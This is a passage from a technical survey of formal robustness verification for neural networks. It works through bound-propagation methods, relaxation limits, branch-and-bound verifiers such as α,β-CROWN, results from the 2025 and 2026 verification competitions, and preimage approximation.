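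Such errors grow from layer to layer in a deep network, so interval propagation alone proves little about ordinary networks. Verifiers mostly use it as a first pass to find clearly stable neurons, as Tjeng and colleagues did. It is also popular in training, where a network can adapt to the method.

### Two lines around each neuron

Linear bounds are more accurate because they keep the input x as a symbol. Suppose the argument z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and let f = ReLU(z). The graph of f is flat from l to 0 and then rises with slope 1 to the height u. The straight line that joins its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u), never dips below the graph, so

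f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. If z is positive, αz is at most z, and if z is negative, αz is at most 0. Therefore

f ≥ αz.

To turn these lines into a bound on the whole network, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU output with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on y, use the lower line if the output's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative. A neuron that is always on becomes z, and one that is always off becomes 0.
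3. Each z is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. Substitute these sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left. The result has the form y ≥ A·x + c and holds for every x in the ball.

Minimising a linear function over a ball is easy. For an l-infinity ball, the worst input moves every coordinate by r in whichever direction lowers the function, which gives

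y ≥ A·x₀ + c − r(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

For an l2 ball, the length of A replaces the sum in brackets, and for an l1 ball, the largest |Aᵢ| does.

Consider again the two-neuron network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x) on the ball of radius r around 0, with r at most 1. The first neuron is always on, so y = 0.5 − x + 0.5·ReLU(x). The remaining ReLU has a positive weight and therefore gets its lower line:

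y ≥ 0.5 − (1 − 0.5α)x.

The worst input is x = r, so the bound is positive as long as r is below 0.5/(1 − 0.5α). With α = 0, the certified radius is 0.5, no better than with intervals. With α = ½ it is about 0.67, and with α = 1 it is 1, the robust radius.

Setting α to 1 everywhere would not be a good general rule. For the output y = 0.5 + x + 0.5·ReLU(x), the worst input is x = −r and the certified radius is 0.5/(1 + 0.5α). This equals the robust radius of 0.5 when α = 0, but is only 1/3 when α = 1.

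Step 2 needs l and u for every unstable neuron. The verifier finds them with the same procedure, starting from the first layer and treating each neuron in turn as the output. The total time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

### Choosing the slopes

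The linear methods of 2018 and 2019 differ mainly in how they set α. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so α = u/(u − l), which is ½ in the example. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, allows the two lines to have different slopes. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, is mathematically identical to CROWN according to Baader and colleagues, although its implementation also accounts for floating-point rounding.

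CROWN and DeepPoly choose α separately for each neuron to minimize the area between the line αz and the ReLU, which is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2. This gives α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if it is smaller. Choosing α this way enlarged the certified radii by up to 26 percent over Fast-Lin in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But the rule depends only on the neuron's bounds, not on the property being certified. In the two-neuron network, u equals |l|, so both choices leave the same area, but one certifies twice the radius of the other.

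*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) chooses the slopes to suit the property being proved. The method, now known as α-CROWN, starts with any permitted slopes, computes the bound and its derivative with respect to every α, and moves each α in the direction that raises the bound, keeping it between 0 and 1. In the example the bound is 0.5 − (1 − 0.5α)r and its derivative is 0.5r, which is always positive, so the procedure raises α to 1. Every α in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the procedure can stop at any point and still return a sound bound. It consists almost entirely of matrix operations that graphics processors perform well. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines this optimisation with case splitting.

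### DualApp: using samples to choose a line

Smooth activation functions also fit between two lines. If a sigmoid bends downwards throughout the range from l to u, the straight line between its ends is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If it bends upwards, the straight line is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If it bends both ways within the range, CROWN can use a line that starts at one end of the curve and is tangent to it further along.

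The best tangent depends on the neuron's true range, which the verifier can only over-approximate. A line that fits the wider range well may fit the true range badly, and the looser line then makes the ranges in the next layer even wider. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect on a sigmoid network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The computed ranges in the second hidden layer are 15 and 21 percent too wide, and those of the two outputs are 72 percent too wide.

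Their tool, DualApp, also under-approximates the true range. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs from the ball and takes the smallest and largest argument that reaches each neuron as the ends of a sampled range. DualApp uses the tangent at the end of the sampled range only if that tangent bounds the curve over the entire over-approximated range. Otherwise, it uses a line through the end of the over-approximated range.

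Suppose the samples reach from −1 to 1 and the over-approximated range is −2 to 2. The tangent to the sigmoid at 1 equals 0.141 at −2, where the sigmoid equals 0.119. The tangent stays above the curve on the whole range, so DualApp can use it as the upper line. If the over-approximated range began at −3, the tangent would equal −0.055 there, below the sigmoid's 0.047, so DualApp could not use it.

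The result is sound because the chosen line is a valid bound over a range that contains every argument the neuron can receive. Poor samples can make the bound looser but not invalid.

Wu and colleagues compared the sampling version of DualApp with four other tools for smooth activations. Their headline figure is that DualApp certified a radius 71 percent larger than RobustVerifier's on an eight-layer network for images of clothing. But another tool, NeWise, certified a radius 3 percent larger than DualApp's on the same network. Across 17 sigmoid networks, DualApp's radius was between 0.2 and 4.2 percent larger than the best of the four rivals' on fifteen, 19 percent larger on one and smaller on one. DualApp was also slower, taking 15 seconds instead of one on a four-layer digit classifier. A second version follows the gradient of each neuron instead of sampling. It certified larger radii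 than the sampling version on all 16 networks in another test, but took even longer.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Backward substitution bounds one quantity at a time. Zonotopes instead carry a description of all neurons in a layer forwards through the network. A zonotope is the set of points

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₘgₘ,

where c is its centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each ε can take any value from −1 to 1. A linear layer simply multiplies the centre and the vectors by W and adds b to the centre, which loses nothing. Two neurons that depend on the same ε remain linked, unlike in interval propagation.

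For an unstable ReLU, the tool encloses the graph between two parallel lines. With λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2, it writes

f = λz + μ + με,

where ε is a new symbol for the unknown position between the lines. In the two-neuron network, λ is ½ and μ is r/4, so

y = 0.5 + r/8 − 0.75x + (r/8)ε,

and its minimum is 0.5 − 0.75r. The certified radius is again about 0.67, because these are the same two lines that Fast-Lin uses.

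Each unstable neuron adds one vector, so the description grows with depth, but the operations are simple and run well on graphics processors. Zonotopes are useful when a later calculation needs the set of possible outputs and not just one limit. The tool CORA, for example, uses zonotopes to verify networks on their own, and it also verifies networks that steer a physical system. In the 2025 competition, CORA came fourth and PyRAT, another zonotope tool, came third.

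A star set has the same form, but its coefficients may satisfy any list of linear constraints instead of each ranging from −1 to 1. A star set can therefore impose all three conditions f ≥ 0, f ≥ z and f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), but finding the smallest or largest value of a neuron then requires solving a linear program. Star sets can also represent the network exactly if the tool splits the set at every unstable neuron.

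The tools NNV and nnenum use star sets. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV first looks for a violation by simulation, then tries a coarse star-set calculation, then a finer one. It computes the exact set only if these fail and the network is small enough. When the property is false, the exact calculation can produce the complete set of inputs that violate it.

### Linear programs and their duals

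The three conditions on f enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. If a verifier imposes them on every unstable neuron and minimises y with a linear-programming solver, it gets a bound at least as good as the one from any choice of α with the same l and u. For the two-neuron network, the triangle gives the exact minimum, 0.5 − 0.5r.

Running a solver on every question is slow, and Wong and Kolter (2018) avoided it by using duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum, so a verifier can use a reasonable guess instead of the optimal solution and still have a sound bound.

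In the example, the verifier has to bound 0.5 − x + 0.5f from below, given that f ≥ 0 and f ≥ x. Weighting the second inequality by α and the first by 1 − α, for any α from 0 to 1, gives f ≥ αx. The dual variables set α, so choosing a dual candidate is the same as choosing the slope of the lower line. Salman and colleagues show that this holds in general. Wong and Kolter's backward calculation becomes Fast-Lin if α = u/(u − l) and CROWN if the slopes follow CROWN's rule.

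If l and u are fixed, optimising every α can at best match the bound from the linear program. But Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear programs verifiers typically used. Those programs kept l and u fixed at values computed by a fast method, whereas α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes that determine l and u.

A neuron in the second layer illustrates the difference. Its argument is z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5, where x lies between −1 and 2. This equals |x| − 0.5, so it is never below −0.5. The area rule sets α to 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, which bounds z from below by x − 0.5 and gives a lower limit of −1.5. The neuron's upper line is then 0.5z + 0.75, which allows an output of 0.5 at x = 0, where the neuron is off. A linear program that uses −1.5 as the lower limit cannot correct this. With α = 0 for both ReLUs, the lower limit is the correct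 −0.5, and the upper line becomes 0.75z + 0.375, which gives 0 at x = 0.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) instead described the ReLU with a quadratic condition. The output f equals ReLU(z) exactly when f ≥ 0, f ≥ z and f(f − z) = 0, since the last condition forces f to be either 0 or z. The products f·f and f·z make the problem difficult, so the relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of actual products meets this requirement, and standard optimisers can handle it.

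Because the matrix also contains products of different neurons, the method captures relations within a layer that the triangle relaxation leaves out. According to Salman and colleagues, neither relaxation is always better. The triangle can be tighter if a layer has only one neuron, while Raghunathan and colleagues give examples in which the semidefinite bound is tighter. The semidefinite method requires much more computation. Its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so ten times as many neurons means a hundred times as many entries, and the method has mostly been used on small networks. It was also unclear how to extend it to other nonlinear steps, such as taking the maximum of several neurons.

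### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019, there were many competing ways to choose lines and dual variables. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU using only its own argument can give a tighter bound than the triangles give when l and u are also as tight as the triangles allow. Switching to a dual does not overcome this limit, even if it is the dual of the original problem instead of the relaxed one. The limit also applies to α-CROWN, since it uses the same kind of lines.

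They computed this limit to find out how good it is. This took two linear programs for every hidden neuron whose range was needed, then one for each rival class. The programs ran on a cluster with 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time in total. The table shows some of the results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient towards a mistake. The exact solver was limited to an hour per image, and its result is a range wherever it ran out of time.

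| Training | r | Broken by attack | Not robust, exact solver | Not certified, best triangle bound | Not certified, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| With certified bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
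| With certified bounds | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the second network, the best triangle bound certified about 10 percent more of the images than the fast method. It still failed on at least 27 percent of all images that the exact solver had proved robust. The gap is much smaller for the last two networks because they were trained to be easy to certify. Such training lowers accuracy, however, and the network in the last row misclassifies 39 percent of the unaltered images.

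Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with attack radii on ten digit images and ten small colour photographs. For digit classifiers trained without certified bounds, the median attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one, and the best triangle bound narrowed this gap only slightly. The sample is small, but given the exact results in the table, weak attacks probably don't explain most of the gap, at least for small networks.

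### Constraints that involve several neurons

The triangles don't capture relations between neurons in the same layer. For example, if two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the first output minus the second always equals x. With x between −1 and 1, separate triangles still allow outputs of 0.5 and 0 at x = 0. Adding the relation as a joint constraint rules out this pair. In 2019, Singh and colleagues developed k-ReLU, a relaxation that computes such constraints for groups of up to k unstable neurons. Joint constraints take considerably more computation to find and solve than separate triangles.

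Groups of unstable neurons are no help if there is only one, as in x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5, compared with 2 from intervals and a true maximum of 1. What is missing here is the relation between the neuron and its individual inputs. Both 0 and x₁ − x₂ are at most 1 − x₂, so

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

and adding x₂ to both sides gives the correct limit of 1. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use constraints of this type. They still treat one neuron at a time but take its separate inputs into account, which puts their method outside the limit of Salman and colleagues. In their experiments, their fast algorithm surpassed the best bound possible under that limit.

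Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. For any convex piecewise linear function of one variable, some network gives exact linear or triangle bounds, while interval propagation cannot be exact even for |x|. With multi-neuron constraints, a network with a single hidden layer is enough to give exact bounds for any piecewise linear function of one variable.

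For some time it was unclear whether multi-neuron constraints could be exact for every network if given enough computing power. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they cannot. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer that outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

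The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2), respectively. A convex set that contains these two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), although no input produces it. At (1, 1), the rest of the network outputs 0, whereas the true minimum is 1. So even a relaxation that handles all neurons of a layer jointly and perfectly gives a lower bound of at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

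Constraints that span several layers could exclude the midpoint by linking u back to x. Mao and colleagues prevent this by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any constraint to link them. This works against any relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the layers, provided the fraction is less than one, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks.

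Mao and colleagues also prove that for any network and input set, there is an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. This requires knowing those values in advance, as they acknowledge, and the same layers would make even interval propagation exact on that set. The max function is better evidence that joint constraints are more powerful. It can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the smallest convex set containing the joint values of the neuron and its inputs gives exact bounds for this network on every box. No network that computes max has exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues conclude that, for networks in general, convex relaxation can give exact answers only when combined with splitting the problem into cases.

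## Branch and bound and the remaining gap, 2018 to 2026

The network that Mao and colleagues built to defeat convex relaxation becomes easy once a verifier splits the problem into cases. Its output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs of two first-layer ReLUs. If either ReLU is off, its term is |0 − 1| = 1, so the output is at least 1. If both are on, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, so the output is at least (1 − u₁) + (1 − u₂) = 3 + 2x₁, which is at least 1 because x₁ ≥ −1. Simple linear bounds suffice in each case, and together they give the exact minimum of 1.

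This way of combining cases and bounds is called branch and bound. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer solvers are all versions of it. They differ in how they bound a case, which case they examine next and where they split it. By recombining these choices, Bunel and colleagues built a verifier about 100 times faster than its predecessors. Later verifiers gained more speed by replacing the linear programs inside the search with the linear bounds of CROWN and similar methods.

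### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole ball. It then repeats four steps:

1. Bound. Compute a lower bound on y for each new case. If the bound is above 0, the case contains no violation, and the verifier removes it from the list.
2. Search. Look for a violation in the remaining cases, either with an attack or by running the real network on the input that gives the lowest bound. If y is 0 or less there, stop with the answer "violated".
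3. Choose. If the list is empty, stop with "proved". If time has run out, stop with "unknown". Otherwise pick an open case, and in it a neuron or an input coordinate to split.
4. Split. Replace the case by two smaller ones and add the condition that defines each. For a neuron, the conditions are that its argument is at least 0 or at most 0. For an input coordinate, they are that it lies above or below some value. Return to step 1.

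In the two-neuron network at radius 0.9, the first neuron is always on, so y = 0.5 − x + 0.5·ReLU(x). With α = 0, the linear bound reaches its minimum of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 at x = 0.9. The real output there is 0.05, so the counterexample is spurious and the verifier has to split. Splitting the second neuron divides the ball at x = 0. The minimum is 0.5 when the neuron is off, where y = 0.5 − x, and 0.05 when it is on, where y = 0.5 − 0.5x. Both are positive, so the property holds. A slope of α = 1 would have proved it without a split, but in larger networks there is often no choice of slopes that works.

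At every stage, the true minimum of y lies between the lowest bound of any case and the lowest output found so far. In the example, this interval runs from −0.4 to 0.05 before the split, and both ends are 0.05 afterwards. Verifiers usually stop once the sign of the minimum is certain, so they rarely compute its exact value.

The order in which a verifier examines the cases matters most when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first violation, whereas proving the property requires verifying every case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* therefore starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a violation.

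### Splitting neurons or inputs

Once a verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each case and the bounds can be exact. Neuron splitting is therefore complete, although n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Input splitting divides the ball into smaller pieces instead. Neurons may stay unstable, but the bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink, so the search eventually ends unless the true minimum is exactly 0.

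With enough input splits, interval arithmetic can also prove the example at radius 0.9. It proves the piece from −0.9 to 0 without further splitting. The other half takes four more splits, each at the midpoint of the piece not yet proved, for a total of six pieces. The narrowest pieces are near x = 0.9, where y comes closest to 0. The linear bound needed only two pieces, which shows why better bounds can be worth the extra computation per piece.

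Whether it is more practical to split inputs or neurons depends largely on the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ for a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values. Tools therefore tend to split inputs for controllers that read a few state variables and neurons for image classifiers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), PyRAT roughly follows this pattern, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

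Choosing the wrong neuron is expensive. A split that leaves the bound unchanged in both halves doubles the remaining work, so verifiers first estimate how much each candidate would raise the bound. A test set named Relusplitter exploits this sensitivity. Its generator rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. One way to do this is to replace a neuron that always outputs z by

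c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

with c somewhere inside the range of z. The expression equals z, but both ReLUs are now unstable.

Sigmoids, sines and other smooth functions have no on and off states, so GenBaB, an extension of branch and bound, splits the function's input range at a chosen point and bounds each part with tighter lines. The function is still curved within each part, so the method cannot guarantee an exact answer, but it often suffices for a proof. One set of networks in the 2026 competition predicts power flows in electricity grids and includes sines and cosines. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses GenBaB, settled 68 of the 69 questions about these networks.

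### β-CROWN: enforcing the split

A linear program can include the condition of a split as one more constraint. Backward substitution has no obvious place for it, because its last step minimises a linear function over the whole ball. In the off case of the example, y = 0.5 − x. The minimum over the whole ball from −0.9 to 0.9 is still −0.4, at x = 0.9, where the neuron is not off. With a single input, the verifier could shorten the interval, but a condition on a neuron deep inside a network usually restricts the input to a region with a much more complicated shape.

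Xu and colleagues used the split to replace the neuron's two lines with the exact function, but their fast bound did not enforce the condition on the input. To keep the method complete, they used a linear-programming solver for cases that were still undecided after every neuron had been split.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed the need for this solver with β-CROWN. They multiply each split condition by a number β ≥ 0 and add it to the bound. In the off case, x is at most 0, so βx is never positive and

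y ≥ 0.5 − x + βx = 0.5 − (1 − β)x.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole ball is 0.5 − 0.9·|1 − β|. This is −0.4 for β = 0, 0.05 for β = 0.5, and 0.5 for β = 1, and 0.5 is the true minimum for the case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust the β's and the slopes α together by gradient ascent and stop as soon as the bound is positive. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

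### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation but keeps all behaviour that matters for the answer. Mixed-integer solvers have generated these inequalities for decades. GCP-CROWN (2022) takes cuts from such a solver and adds them to the linear bound with multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with split conditions. A cut can involve several neurons, including neurons in different layers, so the bounds can be tighter than the single-neuron limit of Salman and colleagues.

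BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, obtains cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neurons 3 and 1 are on and neuron 2 is off. It then drops the condition on neuron 3 and finds that the bound is still positive. So no violation anywhere in the ball can have neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If aᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off, this becomes

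a₁ ≤ a₂.

The inequality also holds for all violations in the part of the search where neuron 3 is off. If neuron 1 is on there, the verifier can treat neuron 2 as on without a further split. The cut excludes some real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour the verifier has already proved safe.

NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a closely related method from logic solvers. It records which combination of splits led to a contradiction and avoids that combination in the rest of the search. Reluplex had already used related ideas to undo several splits at once.

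### Clip-and-Verify: reusing a failed bound

A bound that fails to prove robustness on the whole ball may still prove it on part of the ball. In the example at radius 0.9, the bound y ≥ 0.5 − x is positive for every x below 0.5, so any violation must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. On that interval, the second neuron is always on, and y = 0.5 − 0.5x is at least 0.05. Removing the inputs already proved safe completes the proof without a split.

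*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) applies this idea throughout the search. With many inputs, the bound has the form y ≥ A·x + c, and the verifier shrinks the input box to fit the inputs for which A·x + c is not positive. Split conditions can shrink the box further. If a case requires a neuron to be on, the verifier can discard inputs for which it has proved the neuron off. The smaller box gives tighter ranges for neurons throughout the network, which tighten the next bound. These steps all run on a graphics processor without an external solver.

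The method became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025. In a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the developers report that it cut both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions, which are learned functions used to prove that a controlled system is stable. This result concerns networks with few inputs, where shrinking a box is especially effective.

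### Results in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew, leaving seven scored tools. They competed on 16 regular-track benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include. The 2026 competition, which ended in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools and 24 regular-track benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The table shows how many regular-track questions the leading tools settled.

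| Year and tool | Proved | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| 2025, NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
| 2025, PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| 2026, α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2026, Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 2026, PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 2026, NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

The totals are larger in 2026 mostly because there were more questions. ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison over time because its networks and ten properties have stayed the same. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days on the queries it finished and left five unfinished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor.

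Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second in both tracks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". A tool built this way nearly matched the winner, which suggests that the main techniques are now well documented and that others can reproduce them.

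Another newcomer, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. The table compares its results on each benchmark, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, with those of α,β-CROWN, which helps show how much the search contributes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
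| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 14 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| Networks trained with certified bounds | 60 | 0 | 27 |

Splitting does not explain the whole difference. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and the CIFAR-100 questions excluded images that plain CROWN could certify. On these six benchmarks, SuperSimple found nearly as many violations as α,β-CROWN, 774 compared with 783. An ordinary attack usually finds a violation if one exists, and most of the extra effort of branch and bound goes into proofs.

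The winner left 209 questions in the 2026 regular track unsettled, 190 of them about five sets of image classifiers. It settled every question about ACAS Xu, the taxiing controller and two sets of networks for proving the safety or stability of controlled systems. These networks all have between two and six inputs. Verifiers can now often give exact answers to open-loop questions about such small networks within minutes.

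### Network sizes and the choice of questions

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters, or trained numbers, to 138 million, but at least 60 percent of the 3,373 questions in 2026 concerned networks with fewer than a million. Almost a third of the questions concerned two networks that classify sentences, each with about 4,000 parameters.

VGGNet-16, the network with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 questions. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, but they are easier than one would expect from the network's size. Some allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The overall score does not reflect these differences because every benchmark counts equally, whether it has 12 questions or 1,080.

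The people who propose benchmarks also filter the images to be verified. For the vision transformers, networks that use the attention mechanism of language models, they removed images that an attack could cause the network to misclassify and images that a CROWN-like method could easily certify. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of the remaining 200, or 61.5 percent. Because of this filtering, that percentage does not estimate the share of all images that are certifiably robust.

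The filter also makes wrong proofs harder to detect. The competition's rules require a counterexample to reject a proof, and the filter had removed the images where one was easy to find. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 of these questions, and any wrong ones would probably have gone undetected.

One benchmark allows a direct comparison between filtered and unfiltered questions. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and it settled 95 percent. For the competition he selected 60 questions, ten for each classifier: two that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 63 percent of these, though the average time limit was also shorter, at six minutes.

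Competition results also depend on expert configuration. Tool developers can choose settings for each benchmark, so someone who applies the same verifier to a new network may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning.

### From time-outs to an interval

When a verifier times out on some images, the network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. The unresolved images account for the difference between these two bounds.

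The 60,000 questions provide such intervals for six convolutional networks, which come in a standard and a wider version. The networks classify colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or TinyImageNet, which has 200. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy and time-outs on 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the lower end of the interval, and adding the time-outs gives the upper end, assuming that the verifier showed every other image to be misclassified or to have a violation.

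| Photographs and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Certified plus time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
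| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

In the first two rows, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but its upper limit is two points lower. Either network could be the more robust one. The wide network is harder to verify, and certified accuracy alone cannot show whether its lower score comes from that difficulty or from real fragility.

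At radius 8/255, the intervals are only about 1.3 points wide, so a better verifier could add very little to the certified accuracy of these two networks, which is only about 35 percent. Most of the other images are misclassified or have a violation. All six networks were trained with a method that uses interval bounds to make verification easier, so intervals for ordinary networks may be much wider.

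It is hard to know how many unresolved images are robust. In the selection of 60 questions, α,β-CROWN found 11 violations, and so did SuperSimple using only its attack. This suggests that simple attacks miss few violations in these networks, and that many of the time-outs are robust images without a proof yet. But the count includes only violations that some tool found, and an unsuccessful search can be misleading. On SoundnessBench, whose designers deliberately hid violations from standard attacks, SuperSimple found none of the hidden violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

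### Certified parts of an unsafe input set

An input set fails verification if it contains a single violation, even when most of it is safe. This is a problem for controllers, where the set may cover all the states in which a vehicle is meant to operate. A more useful answer would identify the safe inputs. The set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy a condition is the preimage of that condition.

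Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, compute a certified subset of the safe inputs. They start with the same linear bounds as other verifiers. If y ≥ A·x + c, then every input for which A·x + c is positive is safe, and these inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Branch and bound enlarges the certified region. The method finds a certified polytope in each case, rather than only checking whether the case is safe, and takes the union of these polytopes.

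In the two-neuron network, let x range from −1 to 2. The inputs below 1 are safe and the rest violate the property. The bound with α = 0, y ≥ 0.5 − x, certifies the inputs below 0.5, half of the set. After a split at x = 0, the whole left part is safe. On the right, y = 0.5 − 0.5x certifies every input below 1. Together, the two parts give the exact safe set, two thirds of all inputs.

In larger networks, the method chooses slopes and splits that increase the certified volume. The result can also support a claim such as "at least 90 percent of the inputs are safe", provided the volume calculation is exact or rounds down. Such a percentage weights all inputs equally. But a controller may spend much of its time in the uncertified 10 percent, so the location of the certified region usually matters more than its size.

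INVPROP, by Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), works from the other side and over-approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output. In the example, it can look for the smallest x that violates the property. For a violation, y ≤ 0, so for any γ ≥ 0

x ≥ x + γy ≥ x + γ(0.5 − x).

With γ = 1, this gives x ≥ 0.5, so all violations lie between 0.5 and 2. The second neuron is always on in that range, and the verifier can repeat the calculation with y = 0.5 − 0.5x. With γ = 2, the result is x ≥ 1, the exact limit. Clip-and-Verify tightens its boxes by similar reasoning, and CORA also encloses the unsafe inputs more and more closely.

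Every input outside an over-approximation of the violations is safe, so the two methods can provide the same kind of guarantee. INVPROP is convenient for finding what could cause a known dangerous outcome. Kotha and colleagues used it on a controlled system to work backwards from a set of unsafe states and enclose the earlier states that could lead to them.

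## Controllers that read the state: computing reachable sets

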